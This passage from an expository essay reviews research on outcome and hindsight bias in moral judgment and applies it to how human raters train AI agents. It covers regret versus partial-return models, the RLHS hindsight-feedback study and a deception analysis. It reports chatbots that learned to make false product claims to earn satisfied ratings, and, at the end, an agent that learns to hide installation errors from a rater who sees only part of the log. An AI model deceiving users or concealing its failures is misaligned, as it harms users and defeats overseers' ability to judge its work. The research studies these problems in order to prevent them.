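| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Cushman argues that two mental processes compete. One examines what a person believed and wanted, and largely determines whether people judge an act to be wrong. The other starts from a harm and looks for whoever caused it, and it contributes to blame and punishment. A further experiment supports this account. In one scenario, Jenny tries to burn her partner and fails, but he then burns himself on a different piece of metal. People blame her less than they do when nobody is burned. Cushman's explanation is that the burn leads people to look for its cause, and they find that Jenny didn't cause it. When nobody is burned, they don't begin that search, so her bad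 intentions dominate their judgment.

These stories specify what Jenny believed, but not what she should have believed. Kneer and Machery concentrate on carelessness, where that question matters most. In their main story, Anna leaves her two-year-old son standing beside a full bath while she answers the phone for five minutes, and returns to find him drowned. Beth does the same, but returns to find her son still standing where she left him. In one group of 196 people, each read about either Anna or Beth. Another group of 95 read about both and rated each woman.

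| Question | Effect of result, one story read (d) | Effect of result, both stories read (d) | Readers of both who rated the mothers the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| Permissibility | 0.26 | 0.06 | 96% |
| Blame | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

When people read about both mothers, most apparently don't think that Anna's bad luck makes her more blameworthy. Kneer and Machery conclude that the philosophical puzzle largely disappears, because reflective people don't have the conflicting intuition that creates it. That conclusion may be premature, because people who see both stories may rate the mothers equally just to be consistent, as Baron and Hershey's students may have done when many of them repeated their first grade. Someone can also sincerely believe that Anna and Beth are equally to blame and still treat Anna more coldly. As with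 the heart operation, the figures from people who read only one story are the better guide to everyday grading.

In another experiment, 566 people each read about one mother, either Anna or Beth, and also answered questions about risk. Both groups thought the mother had known and believed the same things. But those who read about Anna put the probability of an accident at 59%, compared with 47% for Beth, and agreed more strongly that she should have realised the danger. The outcome changed what people thought a mother should have known, as the foresight route predicts. In the statistical analysis, the higher probability accounted for nearly all of the difference in negligence ratings, which accounted for part of the difference in ratings of wrongness and punishment.

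In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń (2023) found a similar pattern with a strawberry farmer who spends her flood-protection budget on new kitchens for her workers. In one version the river stays low, and in the other a storm "that nobody saw coming" floods their lodgings and kills three people. Participants blamed her more when the flood happened. But after the researchers accounted for how negligent she seemed and how good her reasons for expecting no flood seemed, the remaining effect on blame was not statistically significant. Such judgments explained only about a third of the effect on punishment, because participants also wanted to punish her more for the deaths themselves.

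An analysis of this kind can't prove which judgment came first. Participants who were angry with Anna might have given higher odds of an accident to justify their anger, especially since Kneer and Machery asked about wrongness or punishment before they asked about risk. Kneer and Skoczeń asked about risk first and still found the pattern, which makes that explanation less likely. But a general dislike of the farmer could still have affected every answer.

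Across the studies, punishment depends heavily on results, while wrongness and permissibility usually depend on them less. The findings differ on blame, which Cushman's participants treated like punishment and Kneer and Machery's treated like wrongness. The two experiments in *They should have known better*, both about a driver, support Kneer and Machery's finding. The result of her driving only slightly affected blame and wrongness, mostly by changing how negligent she seemed. Most participants punished her heavily only if she had been negligent and harm had followed. Cushman's stories included people who meant to cause harm, which may explain part of the disagreement. *Mental states*, a recent review by Kupfer et al. (2026), keeps Cushman's view that wrongness depends chiefly on a person's state of mind, but adds that results can change how people judge that state of mind.

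Participants in these experiments did not rate how good the decision was. In Aiyer and colleagues' heart-surgery replication, some participants rated a physician's decision to operate and others rated a patient's decision to have the operation. The result affected ratings less when the patient decided, but the effect (d = 0.77) was still about as large as the effect on punishment for leaving a child by a bath. Ratings of quality may therefore be as sensitive to results as judgments about punishment, although they can't be ranked exactly because the stories differed. The operation was a close call, so the result may have influenced ratings more easily than in the bath story.

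### What reduces the effect

Kamin and Rachlinski review earlier experiments that failed to reduce hindsight bias by warning people about it, paying them for unbiased answers or making the task more personally relevant. Guilbault and colleagues likewise found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it than in other studies.

Withholding the result removes both routes. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal by Wexler and Schopp to split trials, so that jurors would decide whether a defendant had been negligent before learning what happened. They think this may be the only way to eliminate the bias completely, but it would be hard to arrange because jurors could infer from the trial itself that an accident had probably happened. Evaluators may also need the result as evidence.

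If evaluators must know the result, giving them the odds can help. Across ten experiments with 2,043 people, Kneer and Skoczeń tried three remedies. They asked people to estimate the risk before learning the result, prompted them to think about other possible results, or had an expert state what the probability had been beforehand. The expert's figure worked best, and the other two reduced the bias without removing it. These experiments are also better evidence for the foresight route than the statistical analyses, because the researchers changed the judged probability themselves. However, the result can still affect judgments directly when people know the odds. Baron and Hershey's students knew the odds on the roulette wheel and still gave lower ratings to those who lost.

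Thinking about alternatives seems to reduce hindsight bias only when people work through them in detail. Kamin and Rachlinski had the judge remind a third group of 25 students that hindsight is always 20/20 and ask them to imagine how events could have gone differently. Of these jurors, 56% held the city liable, compared with 58% of those who heard no such warning. In earlier experiments that did reduce the bias, people had to write down reasons why something else might have happened, or list facts that supported other results. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that courts could build this exercise into the verdict form. However, Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, describes one jury instruction as promising, so the wording and timing of instructions may matter.

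Organisations can also choose whether people must answer for how their decisions turned out (outcome accountability) or justify how they reached them (process accountability). Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared the two in *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality* (1996) and found that process accountability improved people's judgments in ways that outcome accountability didn't.

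Lerner and Tetlock's review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), concludes that people think most carefully when they learn, before making up their minds, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience that is well informed, cares about accuracy, and has views they don't know. People tend to say what the audience wants to hear if they know what that is, and to defend what they have already done if they learn about the audience only after committing themselves. If evaluators have to justify their grades, they should therefore know this before grading, and they shouldn't know what grades their supervisor expects. Most of this research is about people making their own judgments, so applying it to people who grade others is an extrapolation.

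Process accountability also has a drawback. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers, in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms* (2017), found that it encourages people to conform to established practice, while outcome accountability encourages them to depart from it. Conformity is useful when the established practice is good, but when it's bad, people can earn approval by following a procedure they have reason to think is wrong. For example, a hospital that graded physicians on whether they had ordered every standard test would reward one who ordered Baron and Hershey's useless X-ray and mark down one who skipped it after working out that it couldn't change the treatment.

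## Whether people comparing an agent's behaviour reward its choices or its results

When developers train an agent on human comparisons, raters judge two clips without giving a reason. The developers therefore have to assume whether raters compared the agent's decisions or the results, and they make that assumption by choosing a formula to interpret the judgments. If raters compared decisions and the formula assumes they compared results, the agent can learn the wrong thing from honest answers.

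### Two formulas for the same answer

Most work in this area assumes that raters compare partial return, the total reward within each clip (or segment). Christiano and colleagues put that total into the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(partial return of A − partial return of B)

Here logistic(x) is shorthand for 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that raters compare how well the agent chose. Their measure is regret:

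regret of a segment = sum over its steps of [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

- s is the situation the agent is in at a given step, and a is the action it takes there.
- V*(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from that situation onward if it always chooses as well as possible.
- Q*(s, a) is the total it can expect if it takes action a now and chooses as well as possible afterwards.

The difference between the two is the average cost of taking action a instead of the best action available. The best action costs nothing and no action can do better than that, so an agent that chooses perfectly has a regret of zero even in a terrible situation. Because less regret is better, A and B swap places in the formula:

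P(A preferred to B) = logistic(regret of B − regret of A)

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a car. In clip A, the car starts from a safe position and speeds toward a brick wall, but the clip ends just before it hits. In clip B, a car that was already about to crash swerves and escapes with a scrape, which was the best its driver could do. Suppose a crash loses 4 points and a scrape loses 1, the crash in clip A has become unavoidable, and each clip contains a single action.

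| | Clip A: speeding at the wall | Clip B: escaping with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | −1 |
| V* at the start | 0 | −1 |
| Q* of the action taken | −4 | −1 |
| Regret | 4 | 0 |

Clip A has the higher partial return, so the first formula gives a 73% chance that a rater prefers it. The regret formula puts the chance at about 2%. Knox and colleagues suspect that most of their readers would prefer clip B, and they are probably right.

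Partial return goes wrong here because the clip ends before the choice's bad consequences appear. The same problem arises throughout a chess game if the only reward comes at the end. Every clip from the middle of the game has a partial return of zero, so a brilliant move scores the same as a blunder.

The choice of formula matters most for agents that take many steps. When a rater compares two single answers from a chatbot, the formulas are mostly equivalent, which is one reason language model developers could put off choosing between them.

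### Adding a roulette wheel

The driver in clip A controlled what happened to the car. Once luck enters, a third measure becomes useful, which Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, call the change in expected return:

change in expected return = partial return + V* at the end − V* at the start

It measures how much better or worse off the agent is after the clip than it could have expected to be at the start. It would penalize the speeding car, because V* at the end of clip A is −4. But it also includes luck, since the agent's final situation depends on more than its choices.

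The prize letter shows how the three measures differ. If the man cares only about average winnings, his best choice is the gamble, so V* at the start is $240. Nothing more can happen after the prize is paid, so V* at the end is zero.

| What the man did | Partial return | Regret | Change in expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambled and won | $300 | $0 | +$60 |
| Gambled and lost | $0 | $0 | −$240 |
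| Took the $200 | $200 | $40 | −$40 |

Only regret gives the two gamblers the same score. A rater who follows either of the other measures will prefer the man who took the $200 to the man who gambled and lost, although the man who gambled made the better choice. That preference is reasonable if the question was which result is preferable, but a developer who treats it as a judgment of the choice is making a mistake. Knox and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons of partial return can fail to reveal which choice is best.

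The grades from Baron and Hershey's students don't fit any of the three columns. The students graded the winning gambler above the losing one, which is inconsistent with regret, and the man who took the $200 above both, which is inconsistent with the other two measures. Real raters probably judge both the choice and the result, so a formula can only approximate their ratings.

### Fifty raters and a delivery van

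Knox and colleagues tested partial return and regret by having people compare clips of a delivery van. The van moves one square at a time on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep costs $50, and either one ends the trip. Each move costs $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. Some squares also hold a coin worth $1 or a roadblock that costs $1.

Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people through an online marketplace. Participants learned these rules by driving the van themselves, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, mostly three moves long. For each pair, they chose the left clip, the right clip, "same" or "can't tell". The researchers dropped 58 people for scoring poorly on a test of the rules and another 35 for preferring a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. That left 50 raters and 1,812 comparisons.

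Regret predicted people's choices modestly better than partial return did. On a standard measure of error, where lower is better and guessing 50% every time scores 0.69, partial return scored 0.62 and regret 0.57. Partial return typically assigned a probability of about 54% to the choices people made, and regret about 56%. Both formulas leave most of the variation in those choices unexplained.

A formula with adjustable weights shows where regret fails to match raters' choices. Without luck, a clip's regret depends on the reward within it, the value of the van's final position and the value of its starting position. Regret counts all three equally, while partial return counts only the reward. When Knox and colleagues fitted the weights to the data, the final position counted 94% as much as the reward, but the starting position counted only 53% as much. Raters therefore cared a great deal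 about where the van ended up, but made only about half the allowance for a bad start that judging only the decisions would require, so a van that drove perfectly from a hopeless position would get too little credit.

Knox and colleagues then used the comparisons to learn a reward function under each formula and worked out how a van would drive if it followed that reward. On their scale, driving at random scores 0 and driving perfectly scores 1. With about 180 or more comparisons, both formulas always produced driving that scored above 0.9. With about 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret formula passed 0.9 more often than the other.

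Partial return did that well only with the help of some pairs that Knox and colleagues had collected specifically to improve its performance, including pairs in which one clip ended early. Without the early endings, partial return scored −12.7, far worse than random driving, while regret scored 0.999. The formula depends only on differences between rewards, so when both clips last three moves, adding $2 to the reward for every move fits the comparisons equally well. But that extra $2 turns a $1 cost of driving into a $1 payment, so the van can keep earning money by never arriving. Much of regret's advantage in training therefore came from this technical weakness in partial return rather than from a better account of what raters think.

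### The van never gets lucky

The van always goes exactly where the driver sends it, so the task involves no chance. This is the study's main limit for our purposes, because without chance, regret and the change in expected return always rank clips the same way.

A rater who judges only the quality of the van's choices will agree on every pair of clips with one who judges only how much money the van gained or lost and how much its prospects changed. This is because a good choice never ends badly on this grid. The 1,812 comparisons therefore show that people look beyond the reward collected during a clip, but they can't show whether people would forgive a driver for bad luck.

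Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and on how the interface presents the question. They also note that a version of regret that includes the effects of luck would suit raters who judge by what they saw happen.

The rule about sheep also depends on the task involving no luck. Only bad driving causes a collision here, so preferring one is a fair sign of inattention. In a task with chance, the same filter would remove careful raters who preferred a sound decision that happened to end in a collision, so a developer who used it would be selecting raters for outcome bias.

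### Changing what raters compare

Three years later, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether developers could get raters to follow whichever formula the learning algorithm assumes. They taught every rater the van's rewards but hid them from the algorithm. They measured how often the rater chose the clip that a formula ranked higher.

Three control groups answered the question "Which path do you prefer?" in tasks without chance. Regret matched 69% to 73% of their choices, and partial return matched 54% to 60%. One of these groups judged a spaceship flying to Earth, with different costs and rewards, so the pattern isn't limited to the van task. Even without steering, people lean toward regret, or toward the change in expected return, which is indistinguishable from regret in these tasks.

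Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of moving raters away from this baseline:

- They displayed each clip's partial return or regret beside it, without telling raters to use the figure.
- They trained raters to calculate one of the measures and to choose by it, with practice pairs and feedback.
- They changed only the question, to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

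| Intervention | Target | Match without it | Match with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the figure | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Displaying the figure | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new task | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new task | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changing the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
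| Changing the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing raters the figures had a large effect in both directions, with about 40 raters in each group. The effect shows how readily people adopt a number they are given. The starting points in those rows are lower partly because that experiment deliberately included many pairs of clips on which the formulas disagree. Developers can rarely use this method directly, because calculating the figures requires the reward function they are trying to learn.

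Training also worked while raters stayed with the van. When they moved on to the spaceship, those trained on partial return kept using it to choose, but those trained on regret chose no differently from an untrained group. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to mental fatigue. Raters trained on regret found it harder to concentrate and rated their own skill at the calculation at 4.6 out of 7, compared with 6.0 for those trained on partial return. There was also less room for improvement, because the untrained group's choices already matched regret 73% of the time.

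Raters agreed with regret more than with partial return, although they found regret harder to calculate. After the van experiment, they reported how often they agreed with the rule they had been taught, on a scale where 7 meant "always agreed". The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return. People taught to choose by partial return, the score so far, followed the rule, but many of them evidently thought it was a poor way to judge a driver.

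This is imperfect support for judging decisions, because the training didn't quite teach raters to do that. To keep the arithmetic simple, the trainers taught the regret group to compare each path's "biggest possible final score", the money earned so far plus the most the van could still earn. This rule ranks two clips the same way regret does if they start from the same place and chance plays no part. If chance were involved, the rule would lead raters to favour a van that had landed in a good position by luck. A developer who used this training for an agent in an unpredictable setting could therefore teach raters the bias it was supposed to prevent.

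Changing the question is easy, but it shifted raters' judgments only toward results. Asking about immediate outcomes raised agreement with partial return by about ten percentage points, while asking about decision-making had no detectable effect. Perhaps raters were already judging decisions as well as they could, or perhaps the word "decision-making" doesn't change how people look at a clip.

These experiments were small, with ten raters per group in the training experiments, nine per group in the question experiment, and about 50 comparisons per rater. The researchers used comparisons as the unit of analysis in their statistical tests, but one person's answers are likely to resemble one another, so one or two unusual raters could have shifted a result. They also excluded 33 of the 60 people recruited for the question experiment. This left mostly raters who understood the task well, and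 a less careful group might respond differently to the same words.

The effect on the learned rewards was mostly favourable but uneven. Rewards learned from van raters trained on regret led to good driving more often than rewards learned from untrained raters. Those learned from van raters trained on partial return did comparatively badly, apparently because the raters' data contained too few early endings. On the spaceship task, training raters on regret seemed to improve the learned rewards even though it hadn't measurably changed the raters' choices, which suggests that some of these differences are noise.

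### Tunnels

One of the experiments did include chance: Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels to the van's map. A van that enters one comes out of another at random, and the trip is free. Entering a tunnel is a good choice far from the destination, because the van will probably come out closer to it, and a bad choice nearby. The van can therefore end up further away after a good choice or closer after a bad one.

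Ten raters answered the plain question about which path they preferred. Their choices matched the change in expected return 67.8% of the time and regret 65.9%. A gap of two points among ten people is far too small to show whether they judged the choice or the result. The two measures also agree about any clip in which the van doesn't enter a tunnel, which makes the test weaker.

Ten others answered the question about better decision-making. If that wording helps people set luck aside, their answers should have agreed with regret more often. Agreement instead fell to 61.2%, while a second measure of fit improved slightly, but neither change was statistically significant.

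A third group answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had designed to favour the change in expected return. The question raised agreement with that measure only slightly, to 69.4%, but on the second measure of fit, it moved raters significantly toward regret. Perhaps it makes raters think like someone about to set off, who can't yet know where the tunnel leads. The wording would be useful if the effect held up, but this explanation is a guess, and the finding was unplanned and came from ten people.

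### Praise for a dog that is getting better

All these formulas assume that the rater simply judges a clip. But people who train a learner often act more like teachers, whose praise depends on the pupil.

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green squares. The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. For the first two rounds, a bad dog walked straight across the green squares, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. Participants rated each step on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

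| The dog's earlier behaviour | Average rating of the first step of the detour |
|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

All three groups saw the dog take the same step to the same place, but people who had seen it do worse praised it for the step, and the others punished it. Partial return and regret cannot explain this difference, because both depend only on what happens in the clip and on the rules of the task.

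MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that such feedback resembles what researchers call the advantage:

advantage = Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s)

Here π is the learner's current way of behaving. Vπ(s) is what the learner can expect if it carries on as usual, and Qπ(s, a) is what it can expect if it takes action a first and then carries on as usual. Regret compares an action with the best one available, while advantage compares it with the learner's usual behaviour. Suppose crossing the green squares is worth 0 points, the detour 6 and the shortest route 10. The regret of choosing the detour is always 4, but its advantage is 6 for a bad dog, 0 for an alright dog and −4 for a good one.

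The ratings don't match the advantage perfectly. An alright dog that repeats its usual detour has an advantage of zero, but people punished it at least as much as they punished the good dog for getting worse. They may have lost patience with a dog that wasn't improving. Still, people rewarded or punished the same step depending on the learner's history. This is a problem for anyone who pools such ratings, because a reward model trained on them without information about the learner can only average the praise and the punishment.

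A rater's expectations of an agent should affect comparisons less than ratings. Someone comparing two clips of the same agent presumably holds both to the same expectations, so these largely cancel out. They can still affect the comparison if the clips come from different stages of training or from agents with different reputations.

### Biscuits as information

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. People who give rewards don't always expect this. Suppose a dog owner gives her dog a biscuit each time he steps along the path toward the house. She means the biscuit as a sign that he's going the right way, but a dog that cares only about biscuits will learn to step back and forth along the path forever.

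Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), used this trap to find out what people mean by a reward. They showed 39 people virtual dogs, each taking a single step on a small map, and asked them to reward or punish every step. The goal was to get the dogs into a house along a path and keep them out of a garden. They also asked participants which mixtures of punishments and rewards a dog would enjoy overall.

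Of the 39 participants, 36 gave feedback that would let a dog earn a net reward by walking in a circle, judging by what the participants said dogs enjoy. With each step scored from −1 to 1, the average dog would gain 1.20 from one loop through the garden and back. A repeat with 80 people gave almost the same result, whether the slider offered treats and shocks or only praise and scolding. In later experiments, Ho and colleagues found that people still gave feedback this way when they trained a dog over time. They conclude that people use rewards mainly to tell a learner what is correct.

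Not everyone used them to comment on the dog's choice, however, even though all the participants were teaching the same lesson. Fifteen rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 judged mainly by the square the dog had stepped onto, and rewarded it for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house. The rest followed other patterns.

Other work supports the idea that rewards and punishments communicate. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, argue that such feedback works best when the learner treats it as information about an action's value. In their example, a mentor praises a student for short, clear sentences, and the student keeps writing them after the mentor stops reading his work. This would make no sense if the student had only wanted the praise. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles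 of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if both communicate the same thing.

An algorithm that makes an agent maximise the sum of people's ratings risks treating comments on the agent's behaviour as rewards to accumulate. Minimising regret gives the agent no reason to loop endlessly, because every pointless step adds to regret and no later step can reduce it.

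Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people often changed their answers when they believed an AI would learn from them. Some overrode their own judgment to instil a norm they wanted the system to follow. This could help or hurt a developer who wants raters to judge decisions rather than results. A rater trying to teach the agent might punish a lucky gamble so that the agent doesn't try it again, or might reward every win to teach it to win. We can't tell which is more likely from the experiments with virtual dogs, because luck never affected how the dogs did.

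### How much the interface decides

Left to themselves, most raters in the van and spaceship experiments didn't just add up the rewards in a clip. They also considered where the agent was heading. The partial return model that some developers assume therefore describes ordinary raters poorly, at least for tasks with many steps. But this doesn't show that raters also excuse bad luck. The only van experiment that involved chance was too small to show whether they do, and the much larger experiment on heart surgery gives little reason to expect it.

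The interface can change raters' judgements substantially, but more easily in some directions than in others. Showing raters a figure changed agreement by 20 percentage points or more, whichever measure it showed. Rewording the question moved raters about ten points toward immediate results, but had no reliable effect when the new wording asked about decisions. This resembles the earlier finding that giving people an expert's estimate of the odds reduced hindsight bias more than prompting them to think about other outcomes. A developer who wants raters to judge an agent's decisions would probably do better to show them the odds the agent faced than to ask them to be fair. That works for a roulette wheel or a tunnel with known exits, but for an agent negotiating a contract or repairing a company's software, somebody would first have to estimate the odds, preferably before learning how the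 job turned out.

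## What models learn from raters who never see the result

Raters in ordinary chat training grade an answer before anyone has acted on it, so the result can't sway them. They have to predict the result, and much of what they know comes from the answer they are grading. A model can therefore earn a higher grade by giving better advice or by making the same advice sound better.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed raters a result before asking for a grade. This remedy looks odd after the experiments with surgeons and roulette wheels, but models trained on those grades gave more honest advice.

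### What a user expects and what a user gets

Liang and colleagues divide an exchange with a chatbot into the conversation and whatever the user does afterwards. The user's utility is a measure of how good the consequences of those later actions are. When the conversation ends, there are two ways to estimate it:

- The foresight value is the average utility the user expects, given what the user believes after talking to the chatbot.
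- The hindsight value is the average utility that a world model predicts. A world model is a program that simulates what happens when the user acts.

One of Liang and colleagues' examples shows how the two can differ. A customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on sale has it. On their scale, buying the cheapest suitable option scores 1, buying a more expensive suitable one scores less, buying nothing scores 0 and buying an unsuitable one scores −1. Suppose the chatbot falsely says that one of the televisions has 8K. The customer is 95% convinced and plans to buy it, thinking it's the cheapest suitable option.

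- Foresight value: 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90
- Hindsight value: 0 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = −1

If the chatbot had admitted that no television qualified, the customer would have bought nothing, and both values would be 0. Raters prefer the lie when they grade on the spot, but prefer the honest answer when they learn what the customer received.

The chatbot's words affect the foresight value by changing what the customer believes about the television. They can affect the hindsight value only by changing what the customer buys, because a sales pitch can't change the television itself. To preserve this limit, the developer leaves the conversation out of the information that the world model uses to predict the facts. The chatbot then has no incentive to exploit any mistakes the world model makes.

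### Training on simulated shoppers

Liang and colleagues built three settings: a shop, a restaurant guide and a catalogue of online courses. In each, a customer chose among three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see the full table of features but the customer couldn't, and the table listed some features as "not specified".

The customers were simulated too, by the language model Llama-3.1-70B. It chatted with the chatbots of two competing stores, chose what to buy from each and gave a preference between the two stores' service. In the immediate version, it gave this preference straight after the conversations and decisions. In the hindsight version, it was first given a simulated result, such as whether the television met the customer's requirement. Each setting supplied 10,000 comparisons for training.

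The table gives the shop results for one small chatbot, Llama-2-7B. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a reward model, and DPO trains directly on the comparisons.

| Training | Feedback | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated result | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated result | 0.35 | 0.18 |

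When the chatbot was trained on immediate feedback, its customers were almost perfectly satisfied but worse off than if they had bought nothing. Training it on ratings given after raters saw simulated results lowered satisfaction but made the average purchase worthwhile. The simulation didn't need to be very good, since utility still reached 0.12 when the chatbot's own small model simulated the results in PPO training.

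The habit of making things up also spread beyond shopping. On question-answering items from HaluEval, a test of whether models can recognise invented information, Llama-3-8B scored 57% before training, 50% after training on immediate feedback in the shop, and 58% after training with simulated results.

A rater who sees a result can still miss what the chatbot left out. In a failure case that Liang and colleagues report, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two had them, at $770 and $950, but the hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only the more expensive one. The customer bought it and it had the right racks, so the result looked fine. Its utility was 770 / 950 = 0.81, but a rater who saw only how the purchase turned out could not notice the missing 0.19. The rater would have to compare the purchase with the best one available, as the regret formula does.

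No person supplied the training grades. Liang and colleagues checked their artificial customer against people in ten scenarios, with 30 people judging each. Its preferred store matched the majority's choice in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. But as they describe it, people chose a store after the conversations and purchases, without seeing how the purchases turned out. The check therefore supports using the language model for immediate grades but provides little evidence about whether it reacts to bad news as a person would.

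### Two hundred real shoppers

Liang and colleagues ran the final test with 200 people recruited online. Each did a shopping task with a chatbot trained on either immediate or hindsight feedback. Participants could ask about prices and the feature they needed, then decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers next learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone then gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

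| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

(The regret rate here comes from buyers' decisions to keep or return the product. It has nothing to do with regret as a measure of an agent's choices.)

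The first row matters most to anyone who trains chatbots on ratings collected at the end of a conversation. Those ratings hardly differed between a chatbot that left people worse off on average and one that helped them. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the ratings did not correlate significantly with how well participants did.

The evidence is narrower than the number of people suggests, because the 200 participants saw only ten shopping scenarios between them. The chatbots' answers were written in advance, so everyone in the same scenario and group responded to the same material. Another ten scenarios could give somewhat different figures, but the direction agrees with the simulated results, which covered two models and all three settings.

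### Why the result made these grades better

Knowing the result made Baron and Hershey's students worse at grading decisions, but seeing one helped Liang and colleagues' raters produce better training data. The effects differed because the students already knew everything the decision-maker knew, while the customer in Liang and colleagues' shop hadn't read the product table that the chatbot had. The result was therefore legitimate evidence about the chatbot's advice.

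The result was also strong evidence about the chatbot's advice. The table showed which televisions in this shop had 8K, so an honest and competent chatbot never needed to recommend one without it. If a customer followed the chatbot's advice and got the wrong television, the chatbot had almost certainly misinformed them. A death on the operating table is much weaker evidence about a surgeon, since 8% of patients die even when the decision to operate is sound.

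The raters also started with different information. Baron and Hershey gave their students accurate odds, while the shoppers had inaccurate beliefs that came from the party they were grading. Learning the result corrected a large error in the shoppers' beliefs, and that benefit could easily outweigh some added outcome bias.

### If the bad result had been bad luck

Suppose the chatbot reads the table correctly and recommends a television that has 8K, but the screen fails on the first evening because of a rare fault. The chatbot couldn't have predicted the fault, so the failure isn't evidence that its advice was bad. People who mark down a physician for an unlucky death would probably mark down the chatbot too, and a model trained on their grades might learn to avoid good products that happened to break.

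Liang and colleagues describe no condition in which sound advice failed by chance. The features in their product table were fixed facts. The closest cases were features listed as "not specified". A chatbot that admits it doesn't know whether a television plays 3D films has done nothing wrong if the customer buys it anyway and is disappointed. But in their published example, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that the television did play them, so a bad result would again have exposed a false statement.

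Part of the fall from 3.74 to 2.65 in the human study is therefore a justified reaction to false claims, and part may be outcome bias, if buyers also punished the chatbot for disappointments that weren't its fault. The study can't separate the two. In a direct test, the chatbot would state the true risk of a fault, and researchers would then choose at random which buyers received a faulty product. If those buyers gave lower ratings than the others, the difference would be outcome bias.

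In theory, the method shouldn't reward luck, because the hindsight value is an average over everything that might happen. A lucky sale and an unlucky sale of the same television have the same value. But a rater who sees one simulated result doesn't see the average. If the gamble in the prize letter instead paid $300 with a probability of 60%, it would be worth $180, and the certain $200 would be better for someone who cares about average winnings. A rater who sees one simulated spin and always prefers the larger payment will prefer the gamble 60% of the time. A reward model that learns from thousands of such comparisons will rank the gamble higher, because they record how often the gamble won but not by how much it won or lost.

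Showing raters more of the future doesn't solve this. Liang and colleagues prove that if a simulation stops after N steps, the part the rater doesn't see can change the difference between two futures by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ is a number below 1 that sets how quickly later rewards lose weight. If γ is 0.9 and each step earns between 0 and 1, the whole future is worth at most 10 points. The unseen part can matter by up to 3.1 points after 10 steps and by only 0.05 after 50. A long simulation therefore gives the rater a nearly complete account of one future, including whatever luck it contains.

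A developer with a simulator can do better by running it 100 times and telling the rater that 60 customers won $300 and 40 won nothing. Those totals show the rater the odds, which should reduce hindsight bias but may not remove outcome bias.

### Raters who see only part of the work

Like the shoppers, people who rate an agent can't see the future, and often they can't see much of the work the agent has already done. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analysed this case mathematically a year before *RLHS*. In its model, a rater sees a partial record, judges how likely each possible version of events is, and grades the average value of those versions.

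Their main example is an agent that installs software while the rater reads a log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention one of the programs, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped it or tried to install it, failed and hid the error. Suppose the rater scores a skipped installation at 0 and a failed one at −5, and thinks there's a 10% chance that a missing program means a hidden failure. The rater then scores the log with the missing program at 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5, but scores a log with an error message at −5. Training on these scores teaches the agent to hide its errors. If the rater instead thought the chance of a hidden failure was 90%, the log with the missing program would score −4.5, and hiding the error would gain the agent only 0.5 points.

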